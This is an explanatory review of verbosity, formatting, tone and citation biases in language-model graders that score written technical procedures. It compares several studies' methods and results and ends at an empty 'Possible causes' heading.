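# Verbosity, fluency and confident-tone bias in language-model graders of technical procedures

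## How a language model grades a written procedure

A large language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to continue any text it is given, which lets it answer questions and follow written instructions. Researchers also use these models to grade written work, much of it produced by other language models. A model used this way is a grader, also called a judge or autograder, and the practice is known as "LLM-as-a-judge". Graders mark summaries, translations and chat replies, and now technical procedures as well. A technical procedure is an ordered set of steps that someone could carry out, such as a recipe, a software fix or a laboratory protocol.

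Some of these scores matter for AI safety. *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (Persaud, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes a grader for laboratory protocols built to help estimate how far language models could contribute to biological risks. In such evaluations, a high score counts as evidence of a dangerous capability and a low score as reassurance. If the grader also responds to an answer's length, polish or confident tone, the score partly measures how the answer is written.

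### Inputs, outputs and formats

*LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes grading as a function with four inputs: the type of evaluation, the criteria, the item under evaluation and, optionally, a reference. The outputs are a result, an explanation and feedback, though a grader need not return all three. In practice the inputs are usually combined into a single block of text, the prompt. The simplest prompt that Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) tested in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* has four parts. An instruction and a scoring scale with a description of each score stay the same for every answer, and together they make up the rubric. The question and the answer change each time.

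A reference answer is a procedure known to be correct, placed in the prompt for comparison. Without one, the grader can rely only on what it learned in training, and Li and colleagues note that this works badly in domains it knows little about.

*StepBench* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 6,885 procedures from the how-to site wikiHow, including one for turning all-purpose flour into cake flour: measure a cup, take out two tablespoons, put in two tablespoons of cornstarch, and sift five times. Suppose a language model has written its own version. In pairwise grading, the grader's prompt contains two answers: "Which of these instructions for making cake flour is better, A or B?" In pointwise grading, it contains one: "Rate these instructions from 1 to 5." Item-by-item grading splits the rubric into yes-or-no points: "Do the instructions replace the removed flour with cornstarch?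 0 or 1."

Pairwise grading suits small differences that are hard to score. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) cites work in which models and humans agree more closely when comparing pairs than when assigning scores. It also lists variants that allow ties, or that separate ties between two good answers from ties between two bad ones. But there isn't always a second answer to compare, and a win gives little information about how good the winner is. Dev and colleagues chose pointwise grading for those reasons. In their item-by-item version, the model grades each item 0 or 1 in a separate pass, and the final score is the sum.

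A grader does not reliably give the same verdict across formats. Li and colleagues note that it may score answer A a 5 and answer B a 4, but not choose A when comparing the two side by side. It may also rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C. So a bias measured in one format may be larger or smaller in another.

### What sets a procedure apart from an essay

A weak paragraph makes an essay slightly worse, but a weak step may make a whole procedure worthless, because the steps depend on one another and must have the right order and quantities.

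*How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) defines a procedure as a sequence of actions aimed at a goal and gives examples of how one can go wrong. In one, a model explains how to sell a share in a jointly owned apartment. The reference has the seller notify the co-owners and wait 30 days for any of them to buy first, but the model goes straight from the notice to the notary and the signing. Each step reads sensibly, but the required wait is missing. In another, a recipe for glazed nuts in a slow cooker leaves out the cooking times, the heat settings and whether the lid is on. Chang and colleagues found that missing or wrong times, quantities and temperatures were common failures.

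A procedure's success also depends on the result of following it, which lies outside the text. One model's answer to the cake flour question in *StepBench* had five steps to the reference's four. It called for repeated sifting "until powdery and smooth" and ended with storage in an airtight container. It never mentioned the necessary cornstarch, so anyone who followed it would end up with sifted all-purpose flour.

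Departures from the reference can also be harmless. The wikiHow procedure for checking how long a Linux computer has been running uses the command "uptime -p"; an answer that uses plain "uptime" gets the same information in a different layout. A grader therefore has to decide which differences matter. For Chang and colleagues, these are critical failures, which they define as omissions, extra actions, contradictions, severe vagueness or other deviations serious enough to prevent the goal from being achieved or make the instructions unusable. Rahmani and colleagues use the same definition.

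For open-ended tasks, carrying out each procedure to see whether it works is rarely practical at scale. The grader has to predict the result from the text alone, and there is some reason to doubt that models do this well. Rahmani and colleagues shuffled the steps of written procedures and had twelve models restore the order. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recovered the reference order for 63.0% of all procedures and 33.1% of those with nine or more steps. Only an exact match counted, so some of the misses may be workable alternative orders. Even so, a model that cannot put steps in order will probably struggle to notice misplaced steps in a procedure it is grading.

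### Why evaluators use graders anyway

Language models are used to grade written procedures mostly because they cost less than human graders. In a small pilot, Dev and colleagues had three research assistants, none of whom had gone beyond introductory college biology, mark 48 answers to specialised biology questions. Each took about four hours, at a cost of $240. GPT-4.1, with the same rubric, took 16 seconds and cost about $0.16. At the rates of a crowd-work platform, the human marking would have cost 400 times as much as the model's, rather than 1,500 times. The original marks came from three biologists with doctorates, whose time is scarcer than the research assistants'. Everyday procedures are also expensive to mark by hand. Chang and colleagues paid $3,600 for three people to label 200 of them, while GPT-5 could mark 7,000 for around $15.

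Experts are still needed despite these savings, because someone has to check the grader against trustworthy marks. Dev and colleagues assume in their comparison that such marks already exist. Persaud and colleagues found signs that their grader matched human experts on laboratory protocols, but they call the result preliminary and say that a more rigorous study is needed. They also say that handling the sequence of steps is an unsolved problem in writing the rubrics.

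Graders also make it easy to give partial scores. If an answer earns credit only when the whole procedure works, every model scores zero until one gets the whole procedure right, so evaluators get no early warning. The biology questions that Dev and colleagues used have between 1 and 22 rubric items each. A model that goes from 5 items to 15 on a 22-item question has improved, even if neither answer would work in practice. However, simply adding up the points can treat a fatal error as the loss of a single point.

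### What counts as bias

A grader is biased if changing only a procedure's length, style or tone, while keeping it exactly as correct and complete, tends to move the score in the same direction across many procedures. If S(y) is the score of the original and S(y′) is the score of the rewrite, the bias is the average of S(y′) − S(y) over many such pairs. An unbiased grader can still score individual procedures wrongly, but its average difference is zero. An unbiased pairwise grader should declare a tie between the two versions or, if the format has no tie, choose each about half the time.

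If the grader scores longer rewrites higher than the originals on average, it has verbosity bias. If it does so for rewrites that are more fluent, better formatted or more technical-sounding, it has style bias. Confident-tone bias is a change in score that comes from replacing hedged wording with assured wording.

This definition excludes random noise, where the same answer gets a 3 on one run and a 4 on the next. It also excludes leniency that applies equally to every answer. A grader that adds a point to everything will mislead anyone who compares its scores with a fixed threshold, but it does not favour one way of writing over another.

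Verbosity bias is the part of a grader's preference for longer procedures that added correct content does not explain. A recipe that says how long to cook the nuts is longer than one that does not, but it deserves the higher mark because it is more complete.

### Why a correlation with length is weak evidence

Longer answers often get higher scores. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports a positive correlation between length and score for its graders. But *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) notes that more informative answers are usually longer, so the correlation alone doesn't show bias. For example, cake flour instructions with the cornstarch step are longer than the same instructions without it, and even a perfect grader would show a positive correlation on answers like these.

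A weak correlation between length and score does not rule out verbosity bias. *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026) finds correlations of at most 0.15 and concludes that verbosity has a limited effect on its scores. That may well be right, and the paper has other evidence, such as long answers from GPT-5 that did not receive higher scores. But if the longer answers in a sample were worse on average, a fair grader would produce a negative correlation, and a grader that favors length could produce one near zero.

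Two papers use better statistics for length bias. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* splits its pairs into those where the better answer is longer and those where it is shorter, then subtracts the grader's accuracy on the second group from its accuracy on the first. A grader that is right 80% of the time when the better answer is longer and 60% when it is shorter has a length bias of 20 points. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, uses regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while allowing for others. The regression uses the difference in length, the grader's identity and the models that wrote the answers to predict which of two answers a grader will choose. The weight on length, estimated separately for each grader, measures the bias. The data are simulated, so the paper demonstrates a method but does not estimate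 the size of the bias in real graders.

These approaches adjust only for what someone has measured, and they usually measure quality with human scores, though human graders make mistakes too. In early trials by Chang and colleagues, many annotators either marked every departure from the reference as critical or overlooked indisputable failures because the surrounding text was coherent.

### Matched pairs

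A matched pair, two versions of the same procedure written for the comparison, avoids much of this. One version reads, "Open the terminal. Type uptime and press Enter." The other reads, "Begin by opening the terminal application on your Linux computer. Once the terminal window has appeared, type the command uptime, and then press the Enter key." The actions are the same, so both versions deserve the same score, however good the procedure is. A third version with a wrong command is worth adding because it exposes a grader that gives everything a 3, which would be useless despite showing no bias on the first two versions. It also allows the effect of padding to be compared with the penalty for a real mistake.

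It is hard to change a procedure's wording without changing its content. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026), a study of how graders read untidy text, alters only spelling and punctuation, using fixed rules that never add, remove or reorder content words, but it notes that nobody verified each altered text. Length is harder to isolate because extra words carry meaning. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used a language model to lengthen answers and acknowledges that its test may confuse length with the quality of the filler. Pairs made by shortening answers only partly address this. Rewriting a procedure can also add a useful temperature or drop a necessary wait, so that the two versions differ in content.

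### Agreement with experts

Most reports on graders give a measure of agreement with human marks, not a matched-pair result or a regression. Two such measures are common.

Mean absolute error is the average distance between the grader's score and the expert's, regardless of which is higher. Dividing it by the length of the scale makes tests with different scales comparable, so an error of 1 on a scale from 0 to 10 becomes 0.10. Cohen's kappa measures agreement on verdicts such as pass and fail, corrected for chance. For example, two graders who each pass 90% of answers at random will agree 82% of the time. Kappa is (a − c) / (1 − c), where a is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

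In a hypothetical example, an expert and a language-model grader each score ten procedures, five short and five long, from 0 to 10. The expert gives both groups the same spread of scores. The grader scores every short procedure one point lower than the expert does, and every long one a point higher.

| Expert's score | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader's score, short procedure | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
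| Grader's score, long procedure | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

The expert and the grader both average 6. The normalized error is 0.10, slightly better than the 0.12 that GPT-4.1 reached on Dev and colleagues' biology questions. With a pass mark of 6, the grader and expert agree on eight of the ten procedures, and kappa is 0.58. This agreement rate is close to what real graders achieve. For example, a small model that Chang and colleagues trained for grading matches the majority of their annotators 80.5% of the time.

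The grader gives a long procedure two points more than a short one of the same quality. Both of its wrong verdicts fit this pattern, since it fails a short procedure that the expert passed and passes a long one that the expert failed. If one language model tends to write short procedures and another long ones, the grader will score the second model two points higher, even where the expert scores them equally.

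Dubois and colleagues point out that agreement measures cannot separate noise from systematic bias. In their simulation, agreement between graders is worse than chance, but it rises substantially once they remove each grader's constant tendency to mark high or low. Dev and colleagues chart the direction of their graders' errors separately from the size, which shows whether a grader is harsh or lenient overall. For the ten procedures above, the measure of direction would be zero.

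## Length: whether longer answers earn higher scores

In tests from 2023, graders often chose the longer of two answers. Results from 2026 are mixed. One test found that some graders reward filler, another found that length had almost no effect on 21 graders, and a third found that newer graders penalise padding.

### Early tests

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues lengthened answers without improving them by repeating items in lists, such as examples of round fruits. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 rated the repetitive list above the original more than 90% of the time, while GPT-4 did so less than 10% of the time, according to *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023).

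Repeated list items are easy to spot, so GPT-4's resistance to them is weak evidence of how it handles ordinary prose. Saito and colleagues had a small language model write 100 answers to each of three creative prompts, one of them for a travel blog post about Hawaii. GPT-4 then compared pairs of answers to the same prompt in both orders, and a preference counted only if it was the same in both. GPT-4 tended to choose the longer answer, and almost always did when the difference in word count was large. The strength of the preference varied by prompt.

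Saito and colleagues point out that this test could not separate length from quality, since the longer blog posts may simply have been better.

Saito and colleagues' second test used conversations that people had already compared. When people had preferred the longer answer, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 usually agreed with them. When people had preferred the shorter one, agreement was low because the models still tended to choose the longer one. The researchers measured bias as this gap in agreement, which was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5.

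Part of such a gap can come from mistakes in the human labels. Suppose the longer answer is really better in 70% of pairs, and people mislabel 20% of all pairs at random. A perfect grader will agree with 90% of the labels that favour the longer answer but only 63% of those that favour the shorter one, because mistakes make up a larger share of the labels for shorter answers. The gap is 27 points even though the grader has no length bias.

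This matters less for Saito and colleagues' purpose of replacing human labellers with a model when training other models, because that grader only has to match people's preferences. A grader of technical procedures has to predict whether the procedure works, and people's preferences are only a rough guide to that.

Saito and colleagues also suggest that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may have learned to use length as a shortcut for judging quality. The people who labelled the conversations in the study tended to favour longer answers too, and the data used to train the models may have had the same tendency.

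### Filler and missing content

*Judging the Judges* (April 2026) tests for length bias without human labels, using pairs of answers whose correct verdict is known in advance. In 50 expansion pairs, a language model lengthened an answer to about 2.8 times its original size by adding elaboration but no new facts, so the correct verdict is a tie. In 25 truncation pairs, a complete answer is paired with a copy cut to about 40% of its length, so the longer one is better. For the cake flour recipe, an expansion might explain at length why the cup of flour should be level, while a truncation might stop before mentioning the cornstarch.

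The score on expansion pairs is the share of pairs in which the grader chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter. It ranges from −1 (always the shorter) to +1 (always the longer). Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44, which is equivalent to choosing the longer answer in 36 of the 50 pairs if there were no ties. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 chose the shorter answer slightly more often, scoring −0.12.

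With only fifty pairs, a neutral grader could score anywhere from −0.28 to 0.28 by chance if there were no ties. That range narrows if ties are common, but −0.12 is still weak evidence that Claude Sonnet 4 favors shorter answers. The results for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are much less likely to be due to chance.

On the truncation pairs, all five graders chose the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time. For GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, this shows that their near-neutral scores on filler don't come from ignoring content. The result is less informative about the two Gemini models, which chose the complete answer every time, because a grader that always picked the longer answer would have done the same. Testing whether they detect missing content would require pairs in which the longer answer is the incomplete one, such as a padded cake flour recipe that omits the cornstarch and a short one that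 includes it.

One line in the list of main claims at the start of the paper's results contradicts these figures. It describes a preference for concise answers across all models, but three of the five scores are positive. The line is probably left over from an earlier version. The paper explains that its original analysis confused an answer's length with its position in the prompt. The longer answer came first in only 34 of the 50 pairs, so counting votes for the first answer gave a different result from counting votes for the longer one.

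The length effect was smaller than the formatting effect for every grader except Llama. None of the paper's prompting strategies reduced the length effect in every model.

### Almost no correlation in 21 graders

In *Reliability without Validity* (June 2026), Norman, Rivera and Hughes reported almost no verbosity bias in any of the 21 graders they tested on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions with pairs of answers that people have compared. For each grader, they correlated the difference in the two answers' lengths with the grader's verdict. The highest correlation was 0.0103, for GPT-4o-mini, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

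Norman and colleagues conclude that graders have become substantially less sensitive to length since 2023, and that people validating graders under standard pairwise rubrics no longer need to make verbosity bias a main focus. They also warn that they tested only one prompt template and one measure, and that the result may not hold for other rubrics or tasks.

The choice of models cannot explain why this differs from the April result, because all five graders from *Judging the Judges* are among the 21.

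| Grader | Preference for filler, *Judging the Judges* | Correlation of length and verdict, Norman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

The columns use different scales, so +0.44 and 0.0011 can't be compared directly. The two measures also don't rank the graders similarly. Claude Sonnet 4 has the lowest filler score and the highest correlation of the five, although differences of a few thousandths mean very little.

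Differences in the data probably explain some of the gap. The two answers in an expansion pair have the same content, so even a slight preference for length can decide the verdict. MT-Bench answers come from different models and often differ in quality, so the same slight preference would change fewer verdicts. The filler also came from a single model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and graders may respond differently to the extra length in ordinary answers.

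It is still unclear why the correlations are so close to zero. The graders agreed with the human verdict on 79% to 85% of the pairs where people had a preference. If people favoured the longer answer even slightly in MT-Bench, graders that agree with them this often should show a positive correlation even if they had no length bias. Chance should also produce larger values. With 2,391 pairs, a grader whose verdicts were unrelated to length would have a correlation further from zero than 0.0103 more often than not.

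An error in the calculation could produce values this small. Norman and colleagues showed the grader each pair of answers in both orders. If the sign of the verdict changed when the answers swapped places but the sign of the length difference did not, each pair would count once for length and once against it. Even a grader that always chose the longer answer would then have a correlation near zero. This is only a conjecture, but others could check it against the individual verdicts, which Norman and colleagues plan to release.

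### A penalty for padding

In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (October 2026) found that all five 2026 language models they tested as graders chose an answer less often when padding made it longer.

The test used 500 mathematics and science questions from CALM, an earlier collection of bias tests. Each question has two answers written by GPT-4-Turbo. Both are meant to be correct and complete, but one is less clear and coherent. CALM pads only the worse answer. Lukassen and colleagues also tested padding on the better answer. In both versions, GPT-4-Turbo wrote the padding, with instructions to add redundant sentences but no new information. In one example, the padding adds phrases such as "interestingly enough" and "it can be firmly concluded" to a short calculation of the price of a pen.

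It matters which answer is padded because the two versions reveal opposite biases. A grader that rewards padding will make more mistakes when the worse answer is padded. One that penalises padding will look accurate in that version but make more mistakes when the better answer is padded. The table gives the share of verdicts that favoured the better answer.

| Grader | No padding | Worse answer padded | Better answer padded |
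|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86% | 72% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 98% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 98% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96% | 97% | 85% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 98% | 87% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98% | 99% | 81% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo rewards padding, as GPT-3.5 did with the repeated lists of 2023. Its accuracy rises when the better answer is padded, but only because it prefers longer answers and the longer one is then correct. The five newer models show the reverse pattern. They would have seemed to have no length bias on CALM's original version of the test.

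Lukassen and colleagues also allowed for random changes of verdict by sending every unpadded prompt twice and subtracting the share of verdicts that changed. They counted an effect as a bias only if the whole 95% confidence interval lay above 5 changed verdicts per 100. When the better answer was padded, the estimates for the five newer models ranged from 10 per 100 for Qwen3.8-27B to 19 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

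The graders were not clearly wrong to change their verdicts. The better answer was better only because it was clearer, and padding makes an answer less clear, so in some pairs padding may have made it the worse answer. The prompt did not allow ties, so a grader that rated the two about equal still had to choose one. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that the rewrites may change more than the intended property, and they did not add their own human checks.

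When a grader scores technical procedures, a penalty for padding could outweigh correctness, which matters more than clarity. These pairs can't be used to test for this because both answers were supposed to be correct. A more relevant test would compare a padded procedure that works with a concise one that has a fatal error.

### What could explain the disagreement

The June and October papers conflict less than their headline results suggest. Neither found a recent language model that clearly rewards length for its own sake. Their results conflict on whether recent models respond to length at all, and several differences in method could explain this.

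Norman and colleagues measured the correlation between length and score across ordinary answers, in which extra length is sometimes useful and sometimes padding. If a grader rewards useful detail and penalises padding, the two effects could cancel, leaving a correlation near zero. Lukassen and colleagues compared verdicts on the same question before and after the answer was padded, so rewards for useful detail could not offset the penalty for padding.

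The prompts and reasoning settings also differed. Lukassen and colleagues used CALM's prompt, which tells the grader to ignore length but also to consider depth and level of detail. The instruction to ignore length might bias a grader against long answers, though nobody has tested this by removing it from the same prompt. The baseline prompt in *Judging the Judges* was minimal and allowed ties. Norman and colleagues switched off or limited the built-in reasoning of several models, while Lukassen and colleagues asked for a short explanation before each verdict and left low-effort reasoning on for two models that require it.

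The newest models may also behave differently from older ones. None of the five models that penalised padding in October was among the 21 graders tested in June. GPT-4o is the only grader in all three papers, and it responds little to length in any of them: −0.04 on filler in April, a correlation of 0.0031 in June, and small drops in accuracy in October whichever answer had the padding. The three papers may therefore disagree partly because graders differ. An evaluator cannot assume that a new model will have the same length bias as the one it replaces, or even a bias in the same direction.

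### How length can raise a rubric score by chance

All three papers from 2026 used pairwise grading. Lukassen and colleagues note that they did not test graders that score single answers. Older work suggests that the grading format matters. Saito and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues in which GPT-4 favoured short summaries on faithfulness and coverage, but the preference was strong only when it graded summaries one at a time.

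Pairwise verdicts can also hide effects that are too small to reverse a choice but could still alter a score. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. In 21% of the cases where padding the better answer left the verdict unchanged, the probability still moved by more than 10 percentage points.

When a grader checks an answer item by item against a rubric, length can raise the score even if the grader is not biased toward long answers, because each additional statement is another chance to match an item. This follows from arithmetic, but none of these experiments measured the size of the effect.

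Suppose a rubric has ten items, and each statement in an answer has a probability p of earning the point for any given item. If the chances are independent, an answer with k statements earns that point with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each statement independently has a 2% chance of matching a given item, an answer with 20 statements has a 33% chance of matching that item at least once, so it scores 3.3 out of 10 on average. With 60 statements of the same quality, the chance is 70% and the average score is 7.0. Real statements are not independent, and an answer that repeats itself gains less than this because a repeated statement usually matches or misses the same items as before. The largest gains come from text that covers many different possibilities.

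Some of these matches are lucky guesses. A model that can't identify what to add to the flour might write, "Add cornstarch, potato starch or baking powder." If the rubric includes a point for replacing the removed flour with cornstarch, a lenient grader may award it. No rubric item deducts a point for the baking powder, so listing more options doesn't lower the score. Here the content has changed along with the length, and the problem is mainly that the rubric rewards correct guesses without penalizing wrong ones.

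Other matches are mistakes by the grader. A long answer might mention that commercial cake flour is finer and that some brands contain cornstarch, but never tell the reader to add any. A grader that awards the point for adding cornstarch has mistaken a remark for an instruction. The remark doesn't change the actions in the procedure, so this is verbosity bias in the matched-pair sense, even though it comes from misreading the answer on individual items.

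An evaluator can look for such mistakes by grading the padding on its own. If a paragraph of general remarks about baking earns points on the cake flour rubric, those points are false matches. A simpler test would be to append instructions for checking a Linux computer's uptime, since nothing in them should earn a point. Neither test would catch lucky guesses. Detecting those requires a rubric that also checks for wrong or conflicting instructions.

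Length can lower a score when the grader looks for faults, because each added statement is another chance for a false alarm. The grader in *How2Everything*, for example, checks whether a procedure contains any critical failure. If each statement has a 1% chance of triggering a false alarm, a correct procedure with 20 statements would pass 82% of the time, and one with 60 statements would pass 55% of the time. A long answer could therefore score higher under one rubric and lower under another, even with the same grader.

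### Consequences for long procedures

Extra text can match rubric items by chance, and this matters more as the rubric grows. Such text can gain at most one point on a question with one rubric item, but it can gain many more on a question with 22, the maximum in the biology questions that Dev and colleagues used. Long procedures tend to need long rubrics, so scores for the most complicated tasks are the most exposed to this effect.

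Length bias could distort comparisons between models. If a new model writes three times as much as an older one, its item-by-item score may rise even if it knows no more about the task. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, that increase would look like a growing capability. Checking how the new model earned each point can help to show whether the improvement is real. It probably is if the points come from specific instructions in the right place, but it may be an effect of length if they come from passing remarks or lists of alternatives.

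Extra text can also make up for the points lost to a fatal error. If one version of a procedure loses a point for omitting a necessary step but gains three by chance from added background, it will outscore a shorter version that works. A pairwise grader with the bias against padding that Lukassen and colleagues found might choose the shorter version, but it might also reject a working procedure for repeating a warning before each step.

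Repetition is sometimes useful in a procedure. A reader halfway through a long recipe may need a reminder that the lid stays on, although the reminder adds no new information. The October test padded short answers to mathematics and science questions, so it doesn't show how graders treat repetition that helps someone carry out a task. A length test for procedures would need to add both useful reminders and empty filler to procedures that work and to procedures that fail.

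## Fluency, formatting and technical-sounding detail

Two procedures with the same steps and length can still differ in style, a word researchers use for at least three things. The first is the quality and tone of the prose, which can be clear and even-tempered or clumsy and emotional. The second is visual formatting, such as headings, bold type and numbered lists. The third is technical-sounding detail, such as exact numbers, specialist terms and cited sources. Unlike the other two, technical-sounding detail makes claims that can be false, such as the temperature for a step.

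### Clear and clumsy prose

Lukassen and colleagues' tests of padding on mathematics and science questions also show how strongly graders prefer clear prose. Some of the deliberately unclear answers are correct but full of slang. Another uses needlessly formal vocabulary, describing a longer walk through a zoo as "an elongated duration of ambulation". Before any padding, the five graders from 2026 almost always chose the clearer answer.

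That choice was reasonable because the prompt asked which answer was more helpful. A grader that only has to decide whether a procedure works should call such a pair a tie.

Emotional tone affected the same graders even more. For 150 of the questions, GPT-4-Turbo rewrote each answer to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful while keeping its conclusion. When the better answer had the emotional tone, the share of verdicts in its favor fell by 55 to 77 percentage points, compared with 16 points for the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Lukassen and colleagues note that an emotional rewrite can also make an answer less clear, so tone may not explain the whole drop.

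As with padding, these pairs can't show how graders weigh prose against correctness.

### Markdown and plain prose

In *Judging the Judges*, Sadman Kabir Soumik tested for formatting bias with 50 pairs of answers, ten on each of five topics. For each pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the same content in plain prose and in markdown, which uses symbols such as asterisks and hash signs to mark bold text, lists and headings. Each grader saw every pair in both orders, so a habit of choosing the first answer would cancel out. The bias score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose.

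Soumik also had two people choose between the versions in 30 of the pairs.

| Grader | Bias score, all pairs | Chose markdown, 30 pairs | Chose prose, 30 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | 97% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | 90% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | 83% | 17% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | 73% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | 53% | 40% |
| Two people | – | 57% | 43% |

If there were no ties, a score of +0.76 would mean the grader chose markdown 88% of the time. GPT-4o's +0.10 is small enough to be due to chance.

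The preference depended on the topic. On mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown every time. On creative writing, Claude Sonnet 4 had no preference and Gemini 2.5 Pro's score was only +0.25. GPT-4o's low average combines a preference for markdown on factual questions (+0.40) and a preference for prose on creative writing (−0.45). Ten questions per topic is too few to be sure of either.

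Asking the graders to reason step by step before giving a verdict helped somewhat, lowering the score from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. With a longer prompt that combined this reasoning with a rubric, the scores were 0.74 and 0.73, respectively.

Soumik concludes from the human verdicts that four of the five graders are biased, not just responding to a real gain in readability. The evidence for this is thin because the verdicts came from only two people, one of whom was Soumik, who knew what the test was for. One person chose markdown 63% of the time and the other 50%, and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs, about as often as expected by chance. Soumik excluded the answers of a third volunteer, who picked "Response 1" for all 30 pairs.

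The paper gives a margin of error of 13 points for the 57%, which puts the upper limit at 70%. That is still far below Gemini 2.5 Pro's 97%, but close to Llama's 73%. Llama's preference is stronger than the 73% suggests, since most of its other verdicts were ties. The margin is also calculated as if the 60 verdicts were independent, but they come from only two people. Another pair might have liked markdown much more or much less.

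The people also saw rendered headings, bullets and bold type, whereas a language model reading text receives the asterisks and hash signs that produce them. Soumik writes that the people and the graders saw the same thing. Because they did not, the human check measures how much the visual layout helps a reader, while the graders were responding to the symbols.

### Cited sources

Authority bias is the tendency to give a claim more credit because it cites a source, whether or not the source supports it. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured it with 150 questions in *Justice or Prejudice?*, the paper that introduced the CALM tests. They used a language model to make up a book, a web address and a quotation from a famous person to go with the answers. The rest of the answer stays the same, so a grader that changes its verdict when one of these is added is responding to the citation.

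Lukassen and colleagues found that most of the citations in CALM's published data belong to other questions, apparently because of a mix-up. They generated new fake citations and added them to the worse and better answers in turn. The table shows the percentage-point change in how often each grader chose the answer with the fake citation.

| Grader | Citation on the worse answer | Citation on the better answer |
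|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +12 | +6 |
| GPT-4o | −13 | −14 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −36 | −32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −19 | −36 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −14 | −39 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −22 | −38 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −22 | −36 |

Only GPT-3.5 Turbo shows authority bias in the usual sense. The others mark an answer down for the citation, and the 2026 models do so heavily.

It is hard to say whether they are wrong to do this. Some of the citations are absurd, such as one that has Nelson Mandela commenting on a bird leaving its nest. An invented source is a good reason to trust an answer less, if the grader detects it. Lukassen and colleagues say only a test with real citations could settle this.

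The older *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) tested real references, though with a single grader, GPT-4o-mini. It appended verified references from academic papers, official documentation and tutorials to answers on the same broad subject. The references did not raise the scores. GPT-4o-mini often called them unnecessary and gave that as a reason for a lower score, so part of the penalty may be for irrelevance rather than fakery. Neither experiment tested references that support one particular value in a procedure, which are more useful than a list at the end.

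Citations also affect models that aren't grading. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, RN and Kumar (2026) gave seven models true and false claims with real citations, fake citations or none. Both real and fake citations raised the rate of hallucination, meaning false or made-up output, and fake citations on true claims raised it most, by 3 to 22 percentage points. The prestige of the cited venue made almost no difference, which would be surprising if the models were simply deferring to authority.

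### Exact values and complex terms

Concreteness bias is a broader tendency to credit specific details, including sources, numbers and complex terms. Gu and colleagues say the harm comes from ignoring whether those details are correct.

*OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024) tests whether graders favour a wrong answer when it has the more impressive detail. In each of the 14 pairs, the longer answer is less than twice the length of the shorter, to limit the effect of length. Each grader judged every pair in both orders, giving 28 verdicts. GPT-4o was right in 26 and GPT-3.5 in 17. PandaLM, a model trained specifically for grading, was right in only 4, far fewer than guessing would give. Gu and colleagues later ran the same test on newer models, and o3-mini got 26 right and DeepSeek R1 all 28.

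These results suggest that stronger models mostly resist the bias, but the test is weak in several ways:

- Park and colleagues found their bias types by studying cases that graders had got wrong, and reused some of those cases in the test. This probably exaggerates the bias, at least for the graders they had studied.
- The pairs mix citations, numbers and terminology, so the scores don't show which of these misled a grader.
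- There is no matching set with the impressive detail removed. A grader that scores near 50% may just be bad at spotting the errors.
- The results are unstable. Mixtral-8x7B got 12 verdicts right for Park and colleagues and 22 for Gu and colleagues, possibly because the prompts differed.

Jargon on its own has been studied even less. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) built its test pairs by having a language model add fake studies and scholarly jargon to wrong answers and make the correct ones casual, hedged or unformatted. These pairs are a tough test for a grader, but if it picks the wrong answer, the cause could be the jargon, the fake studies or the changes to the correct answer.

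Researchers also risk inferring a bias from only a handful of errors. *BiasScope* (2026) describes an automated search for biases, and its list for one small grader, Qwen2.5-1.5B, includes both a preference for specific, detailed information and a preference for simple explanations over detailed ones. The grader could have both preferences on different questions, but then neither label would help much in predicting how it will grade a new answer.

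### Possible causes

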